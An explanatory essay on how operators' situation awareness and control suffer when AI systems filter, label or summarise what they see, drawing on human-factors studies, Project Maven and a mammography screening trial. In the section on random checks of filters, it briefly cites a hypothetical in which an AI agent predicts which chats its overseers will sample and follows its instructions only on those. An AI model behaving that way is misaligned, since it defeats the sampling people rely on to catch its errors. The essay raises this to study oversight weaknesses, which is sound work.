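# Human situation awareness and control when AI systems determine what operators see

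## Situation awareness, automation and human control: the basic concepts

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is going on around them that is relevant to their task. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, developed the idea in the late 1980s and early 1990s, mostly in work on fighter pilots. Others have since applied it to air traffic control, anaesthesia, nuclear power and military command. In much of this work, the operator (the person who watches a situation through a system and can act on it) sees information that software has already selected, marked, combined or condensed, rather than the situation itself. A growing share of that software is AI, but the operator usually keeps the formal power to decide.

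OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a US Army exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in the summer of 2020. An AI program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank as a target and prompted the soldiers on duty to confirm it. When they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Those soldiers were also going through satellite images themselves. An officer could instead have full authority to refuse a strike but see only the images that the software had selected and the labels it had attached to them. That officer would take a school for a warehouse if the software labelled it as one, and would have no reason to ask about a school bus if the software ranked the frame showing it too low to display.

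Systems now in use come fairly close to this. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes computer-vision models that find and label possible targets in live satellite or drone video. The targets then appear in a yellow box on the user's screen. A user who watches the feed can still see what lies outside the box, so the officer's case is harsher. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", a statement that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes at the start of a report on such systems. His promise doesn't specify how much the people making those decisions will be able to see.

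### Three levels of situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer, gave situation awareness its standard definition in 1988 and published the full model behind it in 1995. The model has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what those elements will do next. Endsley and Jones (1997) apply the model to combat in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a report for the US Air Force.

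The simplest failures are those of perception (level 1), in which a pilot does not take in something that is there, such as another aircraft, a mountain or a warning light. In a review of accident reports on commercial airliners, Endsley traced 31% of the accidents involving pilot error to attention problems in acquiring data. The officer in the example also fails at this level, but because the bus never appeared, rather than through inattention.

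An operator who fails at level 2 has seen the elements but not understood what they mean together. A novice may perceive everything that an expert does and still miss that enemy aircraft in a certain pattern and place indicate a certain objective. Endsley and Jones attribute the difference to mental models, the stored patterns with which experienced people recognise a kind of situation almost at once. They connect this with the air war in Vietnam, where most of the pilots who were lost went down within their first ten missions. An officer who sees a crowd outside a building and mistakes a food queue for a gathering of fighters has failed at level 2.

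Level 3 failures are failures to foresee how a situation will change. An operator can know that a building is empty and what it is used for, but not anticipate that lessons begin there in ten minutes.

Projection depends on comprehension, and comprehension depends on perception, so a gap in perception affects both. Expertise may hide such a gap. Endsley and Jones note that experienced people fill in missing data with default values, the characteristics they expect of a thing once they have classified it. This is usually a strength, because information in combat is so often incomplete. But when software supplies the classification, a wrong label may lead operators to fill in a whole set of wrong defaults.

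On this account, situation awareness exists only in a person's mind. A correct database entry for the school does not inform the officer until the officer has read and understood it. Endsley and Jones describe three steps: a system acquires some of what is in the world, the interface shows some of what the system has acquired, and the person absorbs some of what the interface shows. They define "transmission error" as the loss of information at each step. This definition fitted the cockpit displays of the 1990s fairly well. Current software can also add information, such as a mistaken label, a detail that an image model has filled in, or a summary sentence that no document supports. The operator therefore has to notice what has been added as well as what is missing.

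Operators still need systems to process data for them, because there is too much to read raw. The coalition's command centre in the 1991 Gulf War could handle over 700,000 phone calls and 152,000 messages a day, and Endsley and Jones already thought that data flows exceeded what people could sort through. CSIS reports that Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and on considerably more since. Endsley and Jones advise designers to display calculated results where they can. For example, a pilot is better off seeing the time and distance left on the fuel than having to calculate them from fuel, speed and altitude. The advice is sound, but following it removes one of the pilot's chances to notice an odd fuel reading.

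Critics have called the whole concept circular. Investigators infer from a bad decision that the operator had lost awareness, and then give lost awareness as the cause of the bad decision. The charge is fair wherever the bad decision is the only evidence, and it loses most of its force where researchers measure what people know separately from how well they perform. (In AI safety, "situational awareness" often means an AI model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. That is a different subject.)

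### Four stages of automation

The officer's software takes over the looking and leaves the deciding alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, supply a vocabulary for this. They wanted an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, and they divided the work into four stages that roughly follow what a person does unaided:

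- *Information acquisition* is sensing and registering data, including the pointing of sensors and the sorting of what comes in.
- *Information analysis* is drawing inferences from the data, for example by combining readings or predicting a course.
- *Decision selection* is choosing among possible actions.
- *Action implementation* is carrying the choice out.

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system may acquire nearly all the information and make none of the decisions. Five familiar systems compare as follows.

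| System | What the software does | Stage | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Keeps some messages out of the inbox | Information acquisition | Reading and answering the rest |
| Mammogram software | Marks areas that may be tumours | Information acquisition and analysis | Reading the image, recalling the patient or not |
| Summary of a patient's record | Condenses many notes into one page | Information analysis | Diagnosis and treatment |
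| Satellite navigation | Proposes a route | Decision selection | Accepting the route, driving |
| Autopilot holding an altitude | Moves the control surfaces | Action implementation | Setting the altitude, watching the aircraft |

A mediated view is what an operator sees after a system has filtered, marked, fused, reconstructed or summarised the source data, meaning the original sensor readings, images, documents or logs. The spam filter, the mammogram software and the record summary each produce one. A mediated view belongs to the first two stages because it comes before the choice of an action. A system that stops there is an information aid, and one that recommends or ranks actions is a decision aid. Soldiers and doctors tend to say "decision-support system" for either, or for a product that contains both. Maven's yellow box, which marks a vehicle as a potential target, provides information,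 though it is hardly neutral in software built for targeting. The same screen also lets the user compare the strike assets available near a detected target, which is closer to advice.

The boundary matters in public argument because saying that a system "only informs" reassures people. Defense One (2026), drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, reports that Anthropic's language model Claude does not directly provide targeting recommendations in Maven but helps to synchronise other modules and models. In the targeting process Joshi describes, however, an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings like schools, before a specialist matches any target with a munition, so a mistake in the database would precede any recommendation.

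In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that stage models, which are based on human information processing, may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from artificial tasks towards real operating environments. The stages are still useful for classifying systems by what they do, but experiments are needed to show how well people perform with an aid at a given stage.

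### Four forms of mediation

A mediated view can come about in four ways, and a single product often combines several.

*Filtering* removes items, or ranks them so low that nobody opens them. The items that remain on the screen are genuine, but the screen may not indicate what is missing. *Highlighting* marks part of the source data, as the yellow box does. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished the two within information acquisition because highlighting keeps the raw data visible and filtering may not.

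*Fusion or reconstruction* combines several sources into one picture, or fills in what no source recorded. An aircraft symbol on a map may show a position that software has estimated from three radars, none of which put the aircraft exactly there. *Summary* gives the operator a shorter account to read in place of the original documents, logs or footage.

How much a careful operator can still check varies considerably with how the system presents information. If it highlights part of an image, the operator can look outside the highlighted area, provided they have time and think to do so. An operator can compare a summary with the documents, but this takes the hours that the summary was supposed to save. Filtering is harder to check, because the operator would have to ask for items without knowing that they exist. With a fused picture, the source data may be available but useless to the operator,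 because only a specialist could interpret them.

### Automation bias, complacency and Bainbridge's ironies

Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than the evidence justifies. Complacency means checking a system too rarely because it has usually been right. The two overlap, and some researchers treat them as one phenomenon. Both can lead to omission errors, in which the operator misses something because the system did not report it, and to commission errors, in which the operator acts on a false report.

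In 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues found an error of commission in a flight simulator. Every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman reported roughly the reverse in 2005. In a simulation, experienced air traffic controllers used an aid that pointed out conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. The aid failed near the end, and considerably fewer controllers caught the conflict than when they worked without the aid.

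In both experiments the operators had a second source of evidence. The pilots had their other engine instruments and the controllers had the traffic display. The definition of automation bias assumes such a source, since it refers to giving automation more weight than the available evidence justifies. An operator whose only evidence is the mediated view is therefore being reasonable, not biased, in accepting it, even when it is wrong. This seriously limits any remedy that consists of telling people to be more sceptical, because the officer with the mislabelled school has nothing to check the label against.

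The wider problem predates AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, observed that designers who try to eliminate operators because they consider them unreliable still leave them the tasks that cannot be automated. These are mostly monitoring and taking over when something goes wrong, and automation makes both harder. Skills decay without use, so the operator who takes over is out of practice just when the plant needs unusual handling. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Even highly motivated people cannot attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. And if a computer makes decisions because it is faster and takes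 in more information than a person can, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a system "an impossible task". Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Most of this concerns control, but Bainbridge saw the same problem in displays. Automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for it until it is too late to recover. This happened on a China Airlines flight over the Pacific in 1985. One engine lost power, and the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing. When the crew disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and descended steeply. Bainbridge also worried that operators who had practised on computer-generated displays might lose them in an emergency. She repeated a 1977 suggestion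 to wire the main readings directly to the panel and reserve software displays for quantitative detail, an early argument for keeping source data available to operators.

In a later assessment, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch credits Bainbridge's paper with predicting concerns that have since led to incidents and accidents, and considers the problems still unresolved. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) take Bainbridge's "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem worse, and apply this idea to their own discipline's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

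### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough knowledge, time, authority and means to direct a system and answer for its effects. Diplomats, campaigners and lawyers used the phrase in the debate over autonomous weapons to rule out arrangements in which a person is present but has no real influence on what the weapon does.

Theories differ over how much human control is enough. Admiral Cooper's statement covers authority, and the officer in the example has full authority, a working means of refusal and perhaps the time to use it. But the officer may lack a reason to refuse, because the facts that would provide one can reach the officer only through the software.

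## Measuring awareness, and comparing aids that inform with aids that decide

Researchers usually find out what an operator knows by stopping the work and asking. Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) does this in a simulator. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions whose answers can be checked against the simulator's data, such as where the nearest aircraft is and whether it is climbing. The operator answers from memory before the simulation resumes.

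*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) uses typical questions. (This Endsley is Tristan, not Mica.) In the study, 31 people ran a NASA simulation of flight-deck tasks for 24 minutes, with twelve freezes. At each freeze, they answered 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91, six for each level of situation awareness. A perception question might be whether a certain fuel pump was on. A comprehension question might be whether a tank was filling or emptying, which requires knowing the state of every pump connected to it. A projection question might be whether the tank would fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds.

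SAGAT measures what people know separately from how well they perform, which answers the objection that the measure is circular. Its main weakness is that it needs a simulator, because experimenters can't pause a real battle or surgery. The freezes also interrupt the task, and participants who expect questions about pumps may start memorising details about pumps. If the questions are yes-or-no, someone who guesses every answer will get about nine of the 18 right. The score also covers only what the experimenter thought to ask about.

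Real-time probes are one way to avoid the freeze. The experimenter asks a question while the work continues and the screens stay on, and usually times the answer. But the question adds to the operator's workload and may draw attention to something the operator had missed. A correct answer may also mean only that the operator knew where to look. Some researchers don't consider this much of a defect, because they hold that knowing where to look is a large part of awareness.

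Self-ratings are even easier to collect, and they can be used after a real mission. Operators fill in a questionnaire about how well they understood the situation. But they can't lower their ratings to account for things they don't know they missed. An officer who never saw the school bus would have no reason to give a low rating.

Smith and colleagues wanted to measure awareness without interrupting participants. They fitted them with sensors for brain activity, blood flow in the brain, heart, breathing, skin and eyes, and built models to predict the freeze-probe scores from the signals. They judged the models by Q², which compares a model's errors on data it has not seen with the errors of always guessing the average score. A Q² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The models reached 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for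 the total. All of these beat models trained on shuffled scores, so the signals carry some information, but far too little for a supervisor to tell whether a particular operator has understood a situation. The models did worst on comprehension, which is what a misleading display is most likely to damage. Signals of this kind may also be unable to reveal a false belief, since a person's eye movements are probably much the same whether the map they are studying attentively is wrong or correct.

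### Scoring answers against the world

All these methods except self-rating need a set of correct answers, which the experimenter can take from the world or from the display. In most simulators one program drives both, so they agree and the experimenter doesn't have to choose. They stop agreeing when a system filters, labels or reconstructs what the operator sees.

Suppose an experimenter asks an operator about 20 facts. The display is right on 14 of them and wrong on six, and the operator repeats what it showed on all 20. The operator has perfect awareness when scored against the display, but gets 14 out of 20 when scored against the world.

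| Operator | Score against the display | Score against the world |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the display on all 20 facts | 20 | 14 |
| Checks the source data and corrects four of the display's six errors | 16 | 18 |
| Accepts the display but misreads three facts that it had right | 17 | 11 |

The operator who checked knows the most about the situation but scores lowest when answers are graded against the display. An experimenter who graded this way would rank the three operators almost exactly backwards, and a manager who trained people to raise this score would be training them not to check.

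The score against the display is still useful, because comparing it with the score against the world shows whether the fault lies in the display or in how the operator reads it. An operator who scores 20 against the display and 14 against the world has a bad display. An operator who scores 14 on both, using a display that is right about everything, has read it badly. Training may help the second operator but cannot help the first. If operators have no other source, and take in a share *r* of a display that is right on a share *d* of the facts, their expected score against the world is about *d × r* (leaving aside misreadings that happen to be true). If *d* is 0.7, even operators who take in everything on the display can expect to score only about 70%.

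Outside a simulator, the better answer key, a record of what was actually in the building, is hard to get. Someone has to know independently what was there, from a visit, a later inspection or an exercise with planted targets. Otherwise, researchers can measure only whether operators' answers agree with the display.

### Out of the loop

Most experiments on automation and awareness have examined people taking a task back from a machine. Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that makes decisions by applying stored rules, and varied how much control the person kept. Then the expert system failed. People with low situation awareness were slower to decide on their own, and the loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Linda Onnasch and colleagues later calculated a rank correlation of −0.84 between the degree of automation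 and awareness in this experiment, where −1 would mean that awareness fell with every increase in automation.

Human-factors researchers had several explanations for this "out-of-the-loop" problem, including lapses of vigilance and changes in the feedback from the system. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. On that account, people take in less of the information for a decision, even when it is in front of them the whole time, because they no longer have to do anything with it.

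A later experiment is evidence against the approach that result suggests, which is to leave the deciding to people and automate the rest. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people perform a control task at various levels of automation. Awareness was higher and workload lower when the computer selected among the options. Automating implementation helped most while everything worked but hurt recovery when the automation failed. One plausible reason for the higher awareness is that an aid that chooses frees people to watch, at least until another task takes their attention.

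*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) also directly tested task partitioning, the division of a job between person and machine, in a weapons setting. In one condition, a computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. These pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots with full automation, and the paper recommends leaving the release to the pilot for performance reasons. Militaries promise a similar arrangement. But the measures were tracking error and response time, which would not show whether a pilot had noticed that the computer had identified the wrong target.

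### When the aid is wrong

Ice on an aircraft's wing and ice on its tail call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot needs to know which it is. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. One group had no aid, another had a status display that identified the icing condition but left the response to the pilot, and the third had a command display that recommended what to do.

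Pilots with either display did better than unaided pilots when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information hurt performance most with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Their study is probably the best-known evidence that aids that inform are safer than aids that decide.

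This finding depends, though, on the pilots being able to feel how the aircraft was behaving, which contradicted the aid when it was wrong. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), which reviews this work, attributes the harm mainly to pilots who followed the aid despite those cues. A pilot with a status display still had to choose a response, and so had a reason to consult this independent evidence.

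Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman found a similar result in 2007 with a simulated command post, in which 18 people matched friendly units to enemy targets. They compared an information aid with three levels of decision aid. Wrong output from an aid made decisions less accurate than with no aid, most of all when the aid recommended a single best option. The information aid kept its advantage when the aids were usually right, but when they erred more often, it reduced accuracy too. Here as well, people could check an aid against the positions of the units. The pattern goes back at least to a 1990 experiment by Crocoll and Coury. People with an unreliable information aid did better in that experiment than people with an unreliable decision aid, or with both, according to *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*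 (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002).

Manzey and colleagues looked more closely at how people use the evidence they have. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule, in which valves leaked or jammed and sensors failed. The students worked in four conditions, with 14 in each. The control group diagnosed and managed the faults unaided. The second group had an aid that gave a diagnosis, the third had one that also listed the right actions, and the fourth had one that carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. Students could view each reading they needed to check a diagnosis with one mouse click, and it stayed visible for ten seconds. The experimenters told the students that the aid was not perfect and explicitly warned them to check it.

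The aids gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, and then a wrong one. The wrong diagnosis was accepted by 42.9% of students whose aid only diagnosed, 50% of those whose aid also recommended actions, and 35.7% of those whose aid carried the actions out. These differences were not statistically significant, though groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. In the control group, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. So when the aids erred, the one that stopped at information analysis misled roughly as many students as those that also recommended or carried out actions.

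Of the 18 students who went wrong, seven had skipped some of the readings they needed, which is ordinary complacency. More surprisingly, the other 11 had opened every reading they needed and still accepted a diagnosis that the readings contradicted. The students who caught the error slowed down over the conflicting readings, while those who missed it spent no longer on each than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues describe this as looking but not seeing. Judged only by a log of the windows they opened, all 11 would appear to have checked the diagnosis properly.

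### Where the boundary lies

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments to find out where on the path from information to action the danger rises. Their main finding was that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. This is now called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, restated the finding under that name in 2020.

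Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, counting both later stages and fuller automation of a stage as more, and then averaged the rank correlations between degree of automation and each outcome. The average was +0.51 for routine performance (16 studies), −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, when people had to do the job by hand (nine studies), and −0.29 for situation awareness (11 studies). Six of the experiments compared aids on either side of the boundary between information analysis and action selection. The correlations in those were stronger, at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, so Onnasch and colleagues identified that boundary as the critical one. Their explanation is that operators keep their knowledge of the situation fresh when they choose actions themselves.

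The −0.90 correlation is based on less evidence than it seems to be. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. In one of them, the life-support study, students whose aid had recommended actions got better at managing faults by hand during the experiment, as did those with the diagnostic aid. Only the students whose aid had carried out the actions got slightly worse. On that evidence, the important distinction could just as well be between recommending an action and performing it.

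The figure for awareness is also weak, since five of the 11 studies showed a loss, four showed no effect and two showed a gain. Onnasch and colleagues also counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs of lost awareness, which partly reintroduces the old circularity. They acknowledged that they had few studies and that ranks are a crude measure.

The result is also hard to use as support for information aids, because in these experiments a breakdown means that the aid stops and the operator knows it has stopped. When a system labels a school as a warehouse, it keeps running and the screen looks normal, so the user does not take over and has no cue to look again. The experiments that do address wrong output are those on icing, targeting and life support, and they disagree about how much safer an aid is if it only provides information.

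Kaber and colleagues also cast some doubt on the boundary between aids that inform and aids that decide. In their study, students did a simplified air traffic task while automation of one stage of the work switched on and off. They adapted better when that stage was information acquisition or action implementation than when it was analysis or decision-making. This result groups analysis with decision-making, so systems that interpret images or write summaries would fall with the aids that decide.

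### Does the trade-off hold for trained crews?

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning had already questioned whether such findings carry over to complex work, and their slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) list simulator studies of automation going back to 1997. They tested the lumberjack effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), with professional operators in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator.

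Eight crews worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, by hand and with a computerised procedure system set to three degrees of automation. During the scenarios, a valve failed to close. With more automation, the crews handled the failure no worse and scored higher on an awareness questionnaire. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

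Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most serious is that the fault was in a valve while the aid was still working, and a working fault-management aid ought to help with a fault. They also point out that the questionnaire asked which plant parameters were important, not what their values were. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews also answered after the scenario had ended, when they might have already worked out what was wrong. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference, the study had no measure of routine performance for comparison, and it gave little weight to the operators' own ratings, which did show more out-of-the-loop trouble with more automation.

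Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). Some support comes from Balfe and colleagues' *Impact of Automation*, which studied a complex control environment and found the lowest workload and the most consistent performance at the highest level of automation, even during disruptions. Real failures also often begin outside the automation, which weakens the objection about the valve. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, for instance, software acted on readings from a faulty sensor. An operator may not know or care which component was at fault.

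Wickens and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effect applies to real work, and that seems right. The nuclear study hardly tested the same thing as the laboratory studies, so it doesn't refute their findings, but those findings don't establish what experts would do. Neither set of evidence concerns crews whose aid gives them false information, and the simulator crews had a control room full of other instruments.

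### When the system's output is the only view

In all of these experiments, the operators had information besides the aid's output. The pilots had the feel of the aircraft, people in the command post had the positions of the units, the students had the readings, and people who took over the navigation task must have had enough information to navigate. Designers and officials who cite this literature in favour of systems that "only inform" are relying on results from people who could check the aid's output.

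The life-support study gives some idea of what the difference might be. Six of the 14 students with the diagnostic aid (42.9%) accepted its error. The other eight had the readings to go by, and without them would have had no evidence against an aid that had been right 18 times in a row. All 14 were trained, had received a warning and could check with a few clicks, so for people who cannot check, 42.9% is better treated as a lower limit than as an estimate.

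The advantage of status over command displays may also shrink. Suppose a display wrongly reports ice on the tail, and the pilot has no other cue. The pilot will follow the procedure for tail ice whether a command display recommends it or a status display leaves the pilot to choose it, since it is the correct procedure for the reported condition. The aircraft is in equal danger either way. Choosing the action protects people if it leads them to recheck the evidence, but this pilot has no other evidence to check. Where rules or training fix the response to each kind of situation, a system that reports the situation in practice determines the response.

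Operators who keep the choice can still wait, ask for another source or prefer an action they can reverse, and an experienced one may find a report implausible and refuse to act on it. How much this helps depends on how much time they have and how convincing the errors are. It is easier to doubt a report of a tank in a river than a mistaken report of a warehouse in a street of warehouses.

Testers could measure much of this directly by having users work with the system on scenes whose contents the testers know independently. They would plant an error late in a long run of correct output, ask users questions, and score the answers against both the display and the scene. They would run the test twice, once with the source data available to users and once without. If users catch most of the planted errors in the first run and almost none in the second, their safety depends on the source data,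 and calling the system advisory makes them very little safer.

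## Filtering and ranking: items the operator never sees

When a filter makes a mistake, the evidence is usually in the material it removed. Filters for emails, satellite frames and mammograms work in much the same way. A model scores each item by how likely it is to matter. Designers either set a threshold, so that only items scoring above it reach the operator, or rank the items and let the operator read down from the top.

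Ranking can hide items from operators, as filtering does, even though the software deletes nothing. Operators stop reading when they run out of time, so they never see the items ranked below that point. This cutoff moves with the workload. A frame that ranks 150th on a quiet day might rank 600th, with the same score, on a day of heavy fighting. An officer with time for 200 frames would see it only on the quiet day.

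A fixed threshold can also stop working as intended when the incoming items change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 sites, where the data differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold had to be reset.

### Why operators learn about false alarms but not misses

Suppose 10,000 items arrive and 50 of them matter. The filter catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 4% of the other 9,950.

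| | Matters | Doesn't matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator sees | 45 | 398 | 443 |
| Operator doesn't see | 5 | 9,552 | 9,557 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The operator opens 443 items and finds that 398 of them, about nine in ten, are false alarms. After a few weeks, the operator will have a good idea of how often a flag is wrong but will know nothing more about the items the filter didn't flag. If the filter had caught only 25 of the 50 real cases instead of 45, the operator would have opened 423 items and couldn't have told whether the filter was bad or there were fewer real cases that week. Someone who has used such a filter for ten years may sincerely report never having seen it miss anything.

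Complaints therefore push designers only toward higher thresholds. When operators complain about the 398 false alarms, managers raise the threshold and the queue visibly improves, but any additional misses are among the items that nobody reads. Retraining the model on the operators' verdicts has a similar flaw, because operators judge only the items the model flagged.

### What a random check can settle

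A supervisor can check for missed items by reading a random sample of what the operator never sees. Suppose the supervisor reads 300 unseen items and finds none that matter. If a share *p* of the unseen items matters, the chance of finding none is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The supervisor can therefore be 95% confident that the share is no higher than about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives this upper limit as about 3/*n* when *n* random checks find nothing.

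A limit of 1% allows for about 96 real items among the 9,557, and the filter caught only 45. The clean sample is therefore compatible with a filter that misses two-thirds of the real items. Even if there were five real items among the 9,557, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 85% of the time.

If a sample of 3,000 contained no real items, the limit would fall to about 0.1%, or about ten items, and the supervisor could conclude that the filter catches at least four-fifths of the real items. If five real items were hidden, the sample would have about an 85% chance of including at least one. But the supervisor would have to read nearly seven times as many items as the operator, which would undo much of the work the filter saved.

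Where known real items exist, running them through the filter takes less work. If the filter catches 270 out of 300, its true catch rate is probably between 86% and 93%, though only for items like those in the test.

All of this assumes that the picks are random, that the filter's error rate stays constant and that the supervisor recognises a real item when they see it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) analyses a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent monitors chats and flags bomb threats. In one scenario, staff who check samples miscalculate the error rate and adjust the agent wrongly, or fail to adjust it. In another, people planning attacks adopt new coded language, which would make an earlier sample a poor guide to current misses. In a third, the agent can predict which chats the staff will sample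 and follows its instructions only on those. Nobody has observed these failures at a real agency, but the first two could happen with ordinary software.

### Rare targets and the prevalence effect

The assumption about recognition is also doubtful, because people often miss things that rarely appear. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% in a simulated baggage-screening task, and misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

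Explanations differ for why people tend to miss rare targets. Early work proposed that people who rarely find a target become more willing to answer "absent". *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* instead argues that searchers disengage from the task more often when targets are rare. The effect is also hard to eliminate. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked, which was to give searchers bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer. That remedy also increased false alarms.

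A filter changes the prevalence the operator experiences. In the worked example, 0.5% of the incoming items matter, but about 10% of the items in the queue do. This twentyfold rise should help the operator spot the real items that get through, and that benefit could outweigh the loss of the five that the filter removes. A person who read all 10,000 items and missed 30% of the real ones would find 35 of the 50. With the filter, the same person would have to find 35 of the remaining 45 to do equally well, so the filter improves the overall result if it lowers the person's own miss rate from 30% to below about 22%.

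It may well do so, but 10% is still rare by the standards of this research. *Individual differences* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of trials or fewer. If the improvement comes from the operator answering "present" more readily, the operator will also raise more false alarms.

Conditions are much worse for the supervisor, because only about one in 1,900 unseen items is real. If the supervisor overlooks 30% of real items, finding none in a sample of 300 provides only as much evidence as finding none in 210 with perfect detection, and the upper limit on the number of hidden real items rises from 96 to about 137.

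### The MASAI trial

The best evidence in favour of filtering comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a randomised trial within Sweden's national breast screening programme. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI system determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

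In Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, turn on marks the system had placed on the image. The system flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, which radiologists were told to recall for further tests unless the finding was obviously false.

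The cancers were heavily concentrated in examinations with the highest score. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, radiologists in the AI group found 208 cancers in 2,875 examinations with a score of 10, or one in 14. The rate was about one in 212 at scores of 8 and 9, and about one in 5,000 at scores of 1 to 7.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what screening found in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest results, which cover interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives their numbers.

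| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Using AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false positives. The AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, which Lund University announced as "fewer missed cancer cases", but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial ruled out a 20% increase fairly narrowly, as it had set out to do, but it did not establish a decrease. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the 12% difference nonsignificant.

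The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but sensitivity can rise without any fall in interval cancers, because it is calculated here as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have gone unnoticed until at least the next round, and some might never have caused harm. However, Hernström and colleagues found that most were small invasive cancers, with no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive kind that is most likely to be harmless.

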